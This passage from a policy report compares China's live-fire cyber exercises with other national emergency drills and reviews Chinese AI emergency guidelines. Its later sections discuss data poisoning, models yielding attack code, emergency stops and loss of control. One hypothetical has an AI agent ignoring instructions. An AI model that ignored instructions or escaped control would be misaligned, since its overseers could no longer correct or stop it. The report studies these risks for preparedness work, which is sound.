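The evidence lacks a comparison group. Suppose a hundred hospitals suffer forty break-ins one year, take part in an exercise, and suffer twenty the next. The exercise might have caused the drop, but so might a new login system that every hospital had to install that year, or a criminal gang that switched to attacking schools. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to track similar hospitals that had not yet had an exercise.

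BestHub says that the organisers choose the defending organisations at random. If so, the ministry could already compare later break-ins at the chosen organisations with those at eligible organisations that were not chosen. The comparison would be much stronger evidence than anything Qi'anxin has published. However, Qi'anxin's handbook describes a deliberate choice of targets, so BestHub's claim needs checking.

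The same weaknesses have recurred, which is the strongest evidence against a large improvement. The 2025 slides describe attackers getting in through suppliers' trusted access and tricking staff over the messaging service WeChat. They also describe temporary firewall openings that nobody closed, and weaknesses in the login systems that control access to other machines. Nearly all of these would fit into Qi'anxin's list from four years earlier.

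Weaknesses can recur, however, even when participants learn from the exercises. A county hospital taking part for the first time in 2025 may have the same faults that a state bank repaired in 2018. A security team could also improve and still fall behind, because owners have more to repair each year. The national database recorded 20,704 new flaws in 2020, 28% more than the year before, and government bodies have kept moving services online.

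The exercises have very probably helped many of the organisations that took part, if only because an organisation that learns of a vulnerability can fix it. We don't know how much they helped or whether the benefit lasted beyond the exercise. The case that they improved security nationwide is considerably weaker.

### Defences that last as long as the exercise

An owner can do well in an exercise by being unusually careful for three weeks a year. The clearest evidence that some do this is Qi'anxin's complaint about government bodies that switched off business systems, though the company didn't say how many did.

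Other evidence is indirect. The magazine warns defenders against last-minute preparation, which suggests that the practice is common. Most of the experts whom Qi'anxin lent to defence teams in 2020 presumably moved on to other work when the exercise ended, which could have left far fewer people watching those networks. Nobody seems to have published measurements of the same networks before, during and some months after an exercise, so it is impossible to say how much of the protection disappears.

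The magazine advises system owners to disconnect systems that nobody needs, and permanently taking a forgotten server offline does improve security. Closing a tax office's online payment service for two weeks, however, has no lasting security benefit.

Several changes have made temporary defences harder to rely on. Longer rounds make it harder to keep a service offline or pay for extra staff throughout. By 2021, according to Qi'anxin's magazine, the rules called for defenders to keep related business systems running as well as protect the target, which at least discourages switching systems off. Frequent local exercises also mean an organisation may have to defend itself more than once a year.

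Another change, described by Qi'anxin's chairman, Qi Xiangdong, is that some organisers assume the outer defences have already fallen and let the attackers start inside the network. An owner cannot pass this way by blocking every outside address for a few weeks. The exercise also tests the internal network, where many of the weaknesses were in 2020.

These changes would all reduce the problem, but the organisers may not have made them for that reason. Qi'anxin says the longer rounds are meant to make exercises more realistic. A short, unannounced attack a few months later would be a more direct test, because it would catch the network in its everyday state.

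### What the attackers learn

In each exercise, hundreds of people practise breaking into working networks while skilled defenders look for them. Several researchers argue that this practice helps China's security services in their operations abroad.

In *Simulation Meets Reality*, Danowski (2025) calls live-fire exercises one of the main ways the Chinese government builds its cyber capabilities. Between late 2024 and early 2025 the US government indicted or sanctioned three Chinese security companies, i-SOON, Sichuan Silence and Integrity Tech, over alleged links to groups that hack American targets. Danowski found that all three also trained people through live-fire exercises on cyber ranges, and identified 120 companies in China that provide exercises or ranges.

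i-SOON has a more direct connection with the police. Its internal files leaked in 2024, and experts who examined them told Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024) that the company works closely with the Ministry of Public Security and the military. The ministry that organises the national exercises therefore also works with a company that the US government accuses of hacking on the state's behalf. That falls short of showing that i-SOON's hackers learned their trade in the national exercises.

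Talbert makes a similar case about the two state grid companies, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid. Both keep permanent attack and defence teams, and China Southern sends its teams to national exercises. State Grid's teams reportedly found 1,323 flaws in the first five months of 2018. Researchers linked to the two companies have also studied power cuts in Britain, California and the European Union. In 2024, staff of a China Southern subsidiary published a way to generate attack data for Modbus, a protocol industrial machines use to exchange commands. Talbert sees this work as a sign of offensive intent because Modbus is widespread in Western grids.

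The teams' skills would certainly transfer to attacks on foreign grids, but the evidence of intent is weaker. Industrial equipment worldwide uses Modbus, including in China, so a Chinese grid company has good reason to look for flaws in it. The 2024 paper's title describes its neural network method as a way to detect flaws. Any grid company would also want to know why a large foreign grid had failed. Chinese law gives the state ways to ask these teams for help. Talbert's evidence shows that they could help attack a foreign grid if asked, but it doesn't show that they have done so.

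The national exercises have Chinese targets, so attackers can't use them to rehearse an attack on a particular foreign network. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports on leaked files about a training platform where attackers could practise against copies of "the real network environments" of China's opponents in the South China Sea and Indochina. The national exercises do teach attackers how to stay hidden from people who are actively looking for them, which is harder to practise on an unattended copy.

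CSET's survey of ranges predicts that China's work will make Chinese infrastructure better protected and Chinese attacks more effective. The survey also reported no signs, as of 2022, that China had launched a destructive cyberattack on another country's infrastructure, and suggested that this might reflect policy more than a lack of ability.

In *From Vegas to Chengdu* (2024), Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zürich, reaches a similar conclusion about hacking contests and schemes that pay people for finding flaws. Chavane's *A three-beat waltz* (2024) quotes Benincasa's judgment that China's approach has made its operations against foreign targets more effective.

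These sources have different publishers, but some of the same people worked on them. Dakota Cary wrote the CSET survey and, with Benincasa, *Capture the (red) flag* (2024). *LABScon25 Replay*, the page for a recording of Danowski's talk, lists Benincasa as the second speaker. The sources' agreement therefore counts for less than it would if the researchers had worked separately. However, they give evidence that other people can check, including company records and job advertisements.

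It is also unclear how much the national exercises add. Cary and Benincasa counted 129 hacking contests held in China since 2004, of which 54 recur. The police ministry's contest, the Wangding Cup, has drawn more than 35,000 participants in a single year. With so many other ways to find and train hackers, the government would still have plenty of them if it stopped the exercises.

### Where newly found flaws go

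When an attack team finds a zero-day flaw in a login gateway, the network's owner and the manufacturer's other customers all need to know. According to Qi'anxin's magazine, defence teams at the company's clients send the flaws they find to a platform called Butian, where Qi'anxin's experts check them. The experts then warn staff at other sites and update the detection rules in the company's equipment, so an attack that works against one client may fail against another the next day.

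The state also learns about flaws. Cary and Benincasa report that in 2018 the police ministry and the Cyberspace Administration issued a notice requiring participants in hacking contests to disclose the flaws they found to the police and other relevant departments. Hackers also had to apply to the ministry before travelling to contests abroad. Cary and Benincasa write that policymakers had come to see flaws as a national resource. It isn't clear whether the notice also applies to the live exercises.

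National regulations followed in 2021. They require companies that supply a product to report flaws in it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. They also restrict disclosure abroad, though a researcher may still tell a foreign manufacturer about a flaw in its own product. Talbert describes the rules somewhat more broadly, as applying the deadline to researchers and forbidding disclosure abroad. In practice the difference is small for a Chinese login gateway, since its manufacturer has to report a flaw soon after learning of it.

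*China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a report to the US Congress by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, objects that the Chinese government hears about flaws before the public does. Many countries keep a flaw quiet until the manufacturer has repaired it, because an early announcement would help criminals. The Chinese rules are more worrying because the information may reach the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence agency. According to Talbert, an organisation under the ministry runs one of China's national flaw databases and rewards contributors with money and an advantage in winning government contracts.

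An intelligence agency that knows about an unrepaired flaw can use it against foreign customers of the same product. Recorded Future's *China's Evolution into a Leading Global Cyber Power* (2023) observed several Chinese state hacking groups sharing the same attack tools and judged that domestic policy on flaws was "likely" part of the reason. There seems to be no published case of a flaw found in a national exercise being used in an attack abroad. Flaws can still pass from the exercises to intelligence agencies, however, and the attack teams in 2020 were finding the kind that a spy would want.

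### The official account

Chinese officials describe the exercises as purely defensive. The police ministry's instructions in 2025 were about protecting infrastructure and testing important systems, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs presents the country as a victim of American hacking. There is some truth in this, since foreign hackers do attack Chinese networks and the exercises have found weaknesses that their owners needed to repair. Mei Yi, who works at a provincial testing institute in Jiangsu rather than a large security firm, gives the same defensive reasons in *基于实战的网络安全攻防演练探索* (2025).

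The exercises can serve both defence and offence. An engineer who works out how to get from a power company's office email to its substations can show the company how to block that route, or use it against a similar company abroad. The organisers can't teach the defensive skill without the offensive one, and any AI drill that uses real attackers has the same problem.

A flaw is of little use to attackers once the manufacturer has repaired it and customers have installed the repair. The exercises would do more for defence and less for offence if manufacturers heard about new flaws first and repaired them quickly, and if intelligence agencies had no early access to the reports.

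## What do other national emergency drills do differently?

China's cyber exercises mainly test how well one organisation defends its own network. Other national drills test how companies, agencies and ministers work together when defences fail in many places at once. Most of these drills have no real opponent, and most leave participants to fix whatever went wrong.

### Cyber Storm: coordination without an attack

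The United States has held the Cyber Storm exercise roughly every two years since 2006. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, runs it for government bodies and the companies that own critical infrastructure. Cyber Storm simulates attacks rather than carrying them out. CISA (2022) told prospective players that they would stay at their normal workplaces, receive messages (called "injects") about what an attack had done to their organisation, and respond as their procedures required.

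The latest Cyber Storm exercise with a public report took place over three days in April 2024. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024) reports more than 2,200 participants from over 200 organisations, including 35 federal departments and agencies, and says that 11 partner countries took part. A tenth edition is planned for autumn 2026 with about 2,000 participants, according to the announcement in HSToday's *CISA's Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises* (2026).

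In the 2024 scenario, an invented group called the NS9 Snakes exploited badly configured cloud services (computing rented from outside providers). Food businesses suffered most. Deliveries to shops slowed, payments failed at the tills, and confused news reports made matters worse. The controllers, based in Virginia, also ran imitation news and social media sites, so press officers and lawyers had as much to do as engineers.

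Many of the problems CISA found were about who should talk to whom. Staff from the cloud providers sat with the controllers, ready to help customers investigate, but received far fewer enquiries than the planners had expected. Some players hadn't traced the trouble to the cloud by the time the exercise ended, and others may have had enough in-house expertise. Some had bought their cloud services through a reseller and knew nobody at the provider. A few organisations discovered that their main means of communication no longer worked and that they had no documented backup.

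The government had trouble too. Players who reported an incident heard nothing back, which gave them little reason to report the next one. A state government hit in several departments might have to tell the Treasury about its tax office, the federal health department about its health agency and the transport department about its roads. Officials also disagreed about how serious the attack was. CISA and its partner agencies rated it "high", while a group convened by the National Security Council thought its sheer size made it "severe". Time ran out before the special coordination group for such emergencies could fully start work.

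An attack team would not have found most of this. It could break into a hundred food companies without learning that their reports would go to different agencies. Zhang Long complains of the same gap in China, saying that each organisation in a city defends itself separately, and the national exercises do little to test it.

Cyber Storm players learn of the intrusion through injects, so the exercise can't show whether they would have noticed it themselves. CISA tests this separately by sending its own attack team against individual organisations. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports on two of these tests. The team got into both organisations, but a water facility quickly isolated the intruders, while a government body failed to act on its own security alerts. Together, the two American programmes test a wider range of capabilities than the Chinese exercises,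 though China subjects far more organisations to a real attack than the two in that report.

CISA publishes lessons from both programmes, which the Chinese police ministry doesn't seem to do for its exercises. But the Cyber Storm recommendations are only participants' suggestions about what companies and agencies "should" do. The federal government has no formal system for tracking lessons across its national exercises, according to Legis1's (2026) summary of a Congressional Research Service report. Several agencies also run their own exercises without coordinating with one another.

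The lack of enforcement may make companies more willing to admit mistakes, since CISA describes the exercise as a "no-fault" environment and the organisers don't rank or punish participants. Managers of Chinese state enterprises who answer to the police ministry for the result have more reason to repair faults, but also more reason to play them down.

### Locked Shields: a live contest with lawyers and journalists

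Locked Shields is a live-fire exercise on a cyber range, so teams face a real opponent, which Cyber Storm lacks. CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, has organised it every year since 2010. CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026) describes the latest edition, held in April 2026. More than 4,000 people from 41 countries formed 16 teams, each playing a rapid reaction force sent to help an invented ally, Berylia. Over two days, the teams had to defend Berylia's power grid, 5G network, satellite systems and, for the first time, an election system against about 8,000 attacks.

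Most of the teams mixed countries that might have to help each other in a real crisis. Ukraine teamed up with Romania and Moldova (Rozouvan, *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise*, 2026). A NATO team joined Norway and Iceland, working from the Norwegian Cyber Command in Lillehammer (NCIA, *NATO teams up with Norway and Iceland*, 2026).

Because the network is a replica, attackers can do the damage that the Chinese rules forbid. If they reach the controls of Berylia's power grid, they can cut the electricity, and the defenders then have to deal with a blackout.

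The teams also have to handle international law, public communication and national-level decisions. Suppose an attack on Berylia's grid comes through a server in a neutral country, and the engineers want to break into the server and shut it down. The team's lawyer has to tell them whether they may, while the press officer answers a journalist who has heard that the election results are false. The Chinese exercises have rewarded defenders for counter-attacks, but in its account of them Qi'anxin says little about who checks whether such an attack would be lawful outside the exercise.

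The replica also makes the results easier to compare than those of the Chinese exercises. Every team in Locked Shields defends its own copy of the same network, and the attackers follow a common plan so that no team has an easier time than the others. Defenders also have to keep essential services running, which SecurityWeek's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026) treats as the point of the test, so a team would be unlikely to win by switching everything off.

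But the players are specialists who have come for the exercise, and the network isn't their own. A good result is therefore weak evidence that the night shift at a real power company would spot the same intruder. The grid belongs to an imaginary country, so there is no real grid to repair afterwards. Each participating country decides for itself whether to change anything at home.

The public learns how the teams placed but little about their mistakes. A Swedish-French team came third in 2026, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Swedish-French team on the podium at Locked Shields* (2026). The most interesting public lesson comes from a CCDCOE representative, who told Rozouvan that large language models, with few restrictions on their use, were "a massive force multiplier" for both attackers and defenders, and had not existed in their current form a year earlier. CCDCOE has not said which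 side gained more. More than 100 companies contribute to the exercise, several of which sell security products, so its organisers depend on vendors much as the Chinese ones do.

### Emergency Mission: real aircraft, planned fires

Emergency Mission (应急使命) is a series of disaster drills that China's Ministry of Emergency Management helps lead. The drills simulate disasters but use mostly real equipment.

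Two national committees, one for disasters and one for workplace safety, held the 2025 Emergency Mission (应急使命) drill at several sites on the same day in June. According to CCTV News' *“应急使命·2025”极端灾害事故场景新质救援能力检验性演习今天举行* (2025), more than 2,000 responders practised responding to a flood in Heilongjiang, a forest fire, a chemical storage tank fire and a skyscraper fire in Shenzhen. In 2026 the ministry held separate large drills, one for a forest fire with the Chongqing city government on 9 November and one for a skyscraper fire in Guangzhou with the Guangdong provincial government and others on 3 December.

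Xinhua reports that the Chongqing drill brought more than 1,600 people, 150 major pieces of equipment and 40 aircraft to a mountainous county. A command post directed their work in the field. Flying so many aircraft over one fire is dangerous, so the planners separated them by time, area or height. A tabletop exercise can confirm that such a plan exists, but pilots have to fly it to find out whether a helicopter can fill its tank and leave before the next plane arrives.

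The 2025 flood drill tested communications in a similar way. The scenario cut off a village's roads, power and phone network, and responders then launched a drone with a small rocket, according to Huanqiu's *机器狗架基站、无人机运物资 “应急使命·2025”救援黑科技太硬核了* (2025). The drone circled 700 metres above the village, carrying a phone mast that could restore a 4G signal within seven kilometres. A failure in this kind of test is visible to everyone because the phones don't connect.

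Much of the rest follows a plan. The Chongqing drill had 30 set subjects, and CCTV News lists five stages, beginning with prevention by local people and ending with the county watching over the embers. National reinforcements came in the fourth stage. In a drill with a fixed order, they arrive however well the county does, so a commander doesn't have to decide whether to call for them. A fire that follows the plan is also much easier to deal with than an attack team that can change its route. The organisers have a good reason for some scripting, since a surprise change of plan with 40 aircraft overhead could kill somebody.

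CCTV News lists moving people out of danger among the main parts of the Chongqing drill, and Xinhua lists evacuation after an automatic warning among those in Guangzhou. Neither says whether the evacuees were residents or stand-ins, so it is unclear how realistic the evacuations were. Unlike stand-ins, who leave when they are told to, residents may want to go back for a grandparent or a dog. Xinhua also mentions AI-assisted command in Guangzhou but doesn't say whether the commanders practised working without it.

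Official reports of these drills describe successes and hardly any faults. The state broadcaster reported on the 2025 edition even though it was one of the organisers. Officials seem to know that drills can turn into performances. The newspaper Shaanxi Daily says that a provincial flood drill in June 2026, held under the same name, marked a change from "drilling for show" to "drilling for war". Yet that drill had 16 main subjects and 51 smaller ones, all set in advance, and the newspaper doesn't mention anything that went wrong.

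The equipment trials were probably the least scripted part of the Chongqing drill, because the results depended on how well the equipment worked. Organisers compared new equipment in seven contests, including fighting fires on cliffs and pumping water over long distances, and chose some of it for use in the drill.

### Nuclear drills and a surprise on an island

China's national nuclear accident drills, called Shendun (神盾, "divine shield"), included rounds in 2009 and 2015. A national coordination committee for nuclear emergencies, made up of ministries and the military, leads them, and the province and the plant's operator respond at their own levels below it. The accident has to be imaginary, since nobody can damage a reactor for practice.

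China also takes part in international drills. In June 2025 the committee's office sent a medical centre for nuclear accidents to take part in ConvEx-3, an International Atomic Energy Agency exercise, according to China CDC's *“ConvEx-3 (2025)” International Nuclear Emergency Communication Exercise Successfully Concluded* (2025). Radiation crosses borders, so governments need to practise warning one another. Cyberattacks can cross borders much faster, but China's cyber exercises have no obvious international equivalent.

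A much smaller drill in November 2026 shows that Chinese officials can work without a script. On an island in Zhoushan, Zhejiang province, a company learned by telephone that a radioactive source had "gone missing" from one of its inspection devices. The organisers had written no script, gathered no teams beforehand, held no rehearsal and told nobody the time or place, according to the provincial news site Zhejiang Online. The company reported the loss, cleared the area and closed the roads. Officials checked the source's recorded movements, sent in a robot dog with a detector and moved the source into a shielded container.

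Outside experts then listed what had gone wrong. The responders needed a clearer chain of command, and staff from different bodies wore different identification. The people measuring radiation had walked too fast and should have worked in pairs, one to measure and one to record the readings. These faults are small and easy to fix, and a rehearsal would have hidden some of them. Large companies get about two months' notice of a national cyber exercise, so the Zhoushan drill better shows how people perform on an ordinary day. It was also far easier to arrange than a surprise attack on a bank would be.

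### Cygnus: 22 lessons and little follow-up

Britain's Exercise Cygnus produced useful lessons, but the government failed to act on most of them. Public Health England, then the national public health agency, ran the three-day exercise in October 2016 with about 950 participants. It simulated an influenza pandemic in which up to half the population fell ill and between 200,000 and 400,000 people died. The exercise started in the pandemic's seventh week, with hospitals already under severe strain. Ministers took part in simulated meetings of COBR, the government's emergency committee, so Cygnus involved a higher level of government than a typical cyber exercise.

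The organisers concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic, and set out 22 detailed lessons. Local officials, for example, doubted that the social care system could cope if hospitals discharged patients early to free beds. In the spring of 2020, hospitals discharged thousands of patients to care homes.

By the time Covid-19 arrived, the government had completed only eight of the 22 Cygnus recommendations, according to evidence given to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. One reason was that officials had moved from pandemic planning to preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. A draft law written after Cygnus did become the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020. But outsiders could hardly press for the rest, because the government didn't publish the Cygnus report until October 2020, months after a newspaper had printed a leaked copy.

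The Inquiry's first report, in July 2024, criticised the failure to learn from exercises and found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Cygnus was based on a flu that was assumed to spread through the population whatever the government did, so nobody checked whether mass testing or contact tracing could hold it back. Carrying out all 22 lessons would probably have helped care homes much more than it helped contain the virus. Participants in Alice, a smaller coronavirus exercise earlier in 2016, raised contact tracing and quarantine, but the government didn't follow up that exercise properly either.

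The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. It said the government should publish the findings within three months of each exercise, and a plan for who will do what in response within six. These deadlines would make neglect easier to see, but they don't cover carrying out the plan. Britain held a new exercise, Pegasus, in autumn 2025.

The Chinese police ministry's power to summon managers would have helped little after Cygnus, because the central government itself was responsible for many of the unfinished fixes. When ministries fail a drill, someone outside them has to be able to see the results and demand an answer.

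### The drills compared

| Drill | Systems | Opponent | Who makes decisions | Publication | Enforcement of repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's national cyber exercises | Working networks | Real attackers who choose their own route, within rules | Security staff and managers | Ministry doesn't seem to publish results | Police can press owners and summon managers |
| Cyber Storm IX, 2024 | Simulated attack, real workplaces | Scripted, through injects | Technical staff up to senior leaders and federal agencies | Detailed public report | None; recommendations are voluntary |
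| Locked Shields, 2026 | Replica | Real attackers with a common plan | Technical teams, with legal, media and national-level decisions | Placings, few detailed lessons | None; each country decides |
| Emergency Mission, 2025 and 2026 | Real crews and equipment, simulated disaster | None; planned stages | Ministry and provincial or city leaders | News reports with hardly any faults | No public follow-up found |
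| Zhoushan radiation drill, 2026 | Real search, simulated loss | None; no script or notice for responders | Company, county and city officials | Faults reported in the press | Organisers promised to improve their plans |
| Cygnus, 2016 | Simulated pandemic | Scripted | Ministers, health service and local officials | Four years late, after a leak | None; most lessons unfinished when Covid-19 arrived |

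## What AI emergency drills do Chinese rules already ask for?

Under Chinese guidelines, companies that offer generative AI services, such as chatbots, should prepare for emergencies and hold drills. The guidelines aren't binding and mainly cover harmful content, leaked data and attacks on AI systems. They barely mention AI-assisted hacking and don't mention loss of control over AI.

### AI in the national emergency plan

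In February 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a National Emergency Response Plan, which a Peking University newsletter describes as the first new version in nearly 20 years. The plan sets out who takes charge of floods, epidemics, industrial accidents and other emergencies. The text, printed in full by Zhengzhou Daily (2025), mentions AI security once, in a list of things officials should monitor that also includes earthquakes and infectious diseases.

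*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) takes this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. That may be right, but the list is weak evidence because it also includes crop pests and traffic conditions. Another part of the plan defines emergencies in four categories, which are natural disasters, accidents, public health and public security. It counts cybersecurity and data security incidents as accidents but doesn't mention AI. So officials are supposed to watch for trouble from AI, but the plan doesn't treat an AI emergency as a separate type.

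This leaves some doubt about who would be in charge. Under the plan, the Cyberspace Administration coordinates the response to cybersecurity and data incidents, and the National Health Commission handles health emergencies. If terrorists used a model to design a pathogen, the health commission would presumably lead, even though it has no authority over the company that built the model.

Location is also a problem, because the plan normally puts provincial leaders in command of the most serious incidents in their province. A chatbot incident is harder to assign to one province than a flood, since the company might have its office in Hangzhou, its servers in Guizhou and victims all over the country. The plan does allow several regions to respond jointly or under a common superior. A tabletop exercise with three provincial governments could show in an afternoon whether they agree on who that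 superior is.

The plan also requires the national bodies that write emergency plans to schedule regular drills, and officials who neglect them are accountable under Party and government rules. But the duty applies to written plans, so it leads to an AI drill only if a department's plan includes an AI emergency.

Two months later, at a Politburo study session on AI, Xi Jinping called on China to "establish systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response". Xinhua's report is mostly about developing the technology, including advanced chips, basic software and industrial uses, but a line from Xi gives officials a reason to act. Work on AI emergencies was already under way, as China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, had published draft guidelines the previous December.

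### What TC260 asks of companies

TC260 gave the public two weeks to comment on the draft, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency*. China Law & Practice's *Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards* (2025) dates the final guidelines to 15 September 2025, and TC260 released them a week later.

The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories, as MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports. TC260 took the method from a 2023 national standard for cybersecurity incidents, according to Lexis China's *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025). The fullest English summary is in AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the social enterprise Concordia AI, which concentrates on three types:

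- **Content incidents**, in which a service produces harmful or illegal information.
- **Data incidents**, such as leaks, or "poisoning", in which someone plants bad examples in the data used to train a model.
- **Attacks on the service**, in which someone tampers with the model or floods the system with traffic to take it offline.

A company then grades the incident from level 1, the most serious, to level 4, based on the importance of the services and data affected, the business loss and the harm to society. AI-generated misinformation that threatens national security would be level 1, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data would be level 2. Business loss is a poor guide to public danger, because a free model could do great harm without costing its developer anything. The grade therefore depends heavily on how honestly the company judges the harm to society.

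The guidelines divide the work into four phases.

| Phase | What the guidelines ask of providers |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Write a response strategy, set up an incident response team, decide when to involve more senior people, train staff, hold drills and keep test libraries up to date |
| Monitoring and early warning | Watch the model's inputs, outputs and parameters and the system's traffic in real time, with automatic alerts |
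| Emergency handling | Grade the incident, activate the response plan, suspend the service or retrain the model if necessary, and report to regulators |
| Review and improvement | Audit the response, share the lessons, and update strategies, manuals and training |

The 2024 draft included a case of misleading medical information, according to *China's New AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI* (Werner, 2024). To rehearse a case like this, a company could make a test copy of its medical chatbot recommend ten times the safe dose of a heart drug at eleven on a Saturday night. The organisers would then see whether the automatic alert works, whether the engineer on duty knows who may suspend the service, and how long the decision takes.

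The company could also put five managers in a meeting room for an hour and ask them what they would do. Either exercise would probably count as a drill. The summaries by Concordia AI and Lexis China don't mention a minimum frequency, an attack team or an outside observer.

TC260 (2020), a national standard for cybersecurity emergency exercises, gives more detailed advice. It compares common types of exercise and provides a library of scenarios and templates for each step. But the standard is older than today's chatbots, so a company would probably have to write its own AI scenarios.

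The guidelines are also aimed at the companies that provide AI services rather than the organisations that use them. A hospital that relies on a chatbot to sort incoming patients needs to know how staff will work if the provider suspends the service. The provider's drill won't test that unless the hospital takes part.

### How much force the guidelines have

A company doesn't break the law by ignoring the guidelines, which rank below a national standard and well below a law. The preface to a TC260 draft from January 2026 describes the series they belong to as technical documents meant to publicise standards and give practical guidance.

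Other rules are stricter. Since August 2023, providers of public AI services that could sway opinion have had to register them with regulators and pass a security assessment first. A recommended national standard, in effect since November 2025, sets detailed criteria for these assessments and calls for plans to manage security emergencies. But CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), an English translation of the standard, questions whether regulators can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

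Cybersecurity law adds little that is specific to AI. AI companies, like any other network operator, need an emergency plan, and they must hold drills if they count as critical infrastructure. The article on AI that legislators added in October 2025 creates no new duties for developers, according to Concordia AI.

A provider therefore has good reason to write an emergency plan but much less reason to practise it. Regulators can read the plan when a company registers its service, but they can't tell from it whether the weekend staff could carry it out. They could get a much better idea by also asking for the record of a recent drill, including what went wrong.

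### Weapons and loss of control

Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) describes the guidelines as a content control standard, though they also cover stolen data and tampered models. According to Concordia AI, they refer only briefly to AI-driven cyberattacks and don't mention other dangerous misuse or loss of control.

Even hacking appears partly as a content problem, since one example of harmful content is a service that shares hacking techniques. A drill based on this example would probably have staff block the answer and report the incident. If the user had already attacked a hospital, staff might not think to warn it.

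Another document from September 2025, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, covers more extreme dangers. TC260 published it with the national computer emergency centre, CNCERT. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), the Framework warns that terrorists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It calls this a "loss of control" over knowledge, though it is a form of misuse. The Framework also covers loss of control over the AI system itself.

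To reduce weapons risks, the Framework recommends keeping sensitive material out of the training data. To guard against loss of control, it suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* adds that developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model. All of these measures would be good subjects for a drill, because an untested emergency stop may not work.

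The Framework is weaker on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It warns that criminals could turn these models into malicious ones and proposes a stronger assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another, a remedy Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. A one-click stop wouldn't help much either, because the developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

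The Framework has five risk levels, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. An AI system's level depends on what it is used for, how capable it is and how widely people use it. These levels apply before anything goes wrong, whereas the four levels in the emergency guidelines apply to incidents that have already begun. An organiser could use the Framework's levels to decide which systems most need a drill.

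Like the guidelines, the Framework isn't binding. But Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards faster than the United States would. Ten days after publishing the Framework, TC260 was inviting organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks.

Drills for loss of control may come later. AI Safety in China reports that in November 2025 CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, rated loss of control a "medium-low" priority for governance because it would be very harmful but seemed unlikely in the near term. CAICT had stronger evidence about hacking. It tested 15 open-source coding models and found that people without expertise could get working attack code in 32.7% of attempts.

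This is a good reason to rehearse AI-assisted hacking first, but not to leave out loss of control. Staff get some practice at common incidents in their ordinary work, but a drill may be their only practice for a rare one. Similar logic underlies the national plan's instruction to officials to escalate quickly in extreme events that are unlikely but very dangerous.

Anyone who writes such a drill must first decide what counts as loss of control. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term as applied to AI in Chinese-language literature. Without one, an engineer who sees an AI agent ignoring instructions can't easily tell whether to file a bug report or activate an emergency plan.

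It also isn't settled who could order developers to stop. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the State Council to have explicit power to suspend the development or use of especially dangerous AI. An expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the Cyberspace Administration organises, has proposed international protocols for halting risky experiments and withdrawing models. A tabletop exercise could test both proposals before anyone wrote them into law.

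### Thresholds first, exercises afterwards

Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require "frontier safety policies" from the developers of the most advanced models. In such a policy, a company commits in advance to specific precautions if its model turns out to have a specified dangerous ability. For example, it might promise not to release any model that can guide a beginner through making a pathogen until outside testers can't get around the model's safeguards. The company would test its models at set intervals for the abilities named in its policy.

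The main advantage is that the company decides before the crisis, preferably before it has a launch date to protect. Zhang and colleagues suggest that regulators refuse to register a model unless its developer has such a policy and the model has passed tests for dangerous abilities.

Zhang and colleagues have good reason to want a legal requirement. Three Chinese companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so by the time of the paper. In the United States, Anthropic published the first such policy in 2023, then in February 2026 dropped its commitment to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Thresholds also have limits, as Zhang and colleagues admit, because they work best for dangers that someone has thought of and knows how to measure.

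Exercises play a small part in the proposal by Zhang and colleagues, which concentrates on preventing emergencies. They compare their aim to fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes. They recommend regular tabletop exercises that simulate past incidents and near misses, but place them in the recovery phase, after an emergency. TC260 instead lists drills under preparation, though Werner's summary of the 2024 draft also mentions simulations in the final review.

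If a company waits for an incident before it holds an exercise, its staff will face their first serious emergency without practice. Its later exercises may also resemble the last incident too closely. Britain's Exercise Cygnus had a similar weakness, since it prepared officials for influenza and the next pandemic was a coronavirus.

Invented scenarios are limited to what the planners can imagine. A near miss can reveal a problem nobody would have thought to include, such as an alert that went to an engineer who had left the company. Developers should therefore hold a first drill before they release a model and use real incidents to improve later ones.

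The thresholds could also help decide when to hold a drill. If tests showed that a new model could break into company networks, its developer and CNCERT could rehearse their response to a criminal attack before the public got access. Zhang and colleagues don't propose this, but it would fit easily into their scheme.

Exercises on near misses depend on people reporting them, and an engineer who expects to be blamed for a near miss will probably keep quiet about it. Zhang and colleagues recommend "blameless" investigations, which look for the causes of a failure without punishing anyone. That would be a change from the Chinese cyber exercises, where organisers rank the participants and the police can summon managers over unrepaired weaknesses.

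### OpenClaw: a partial test

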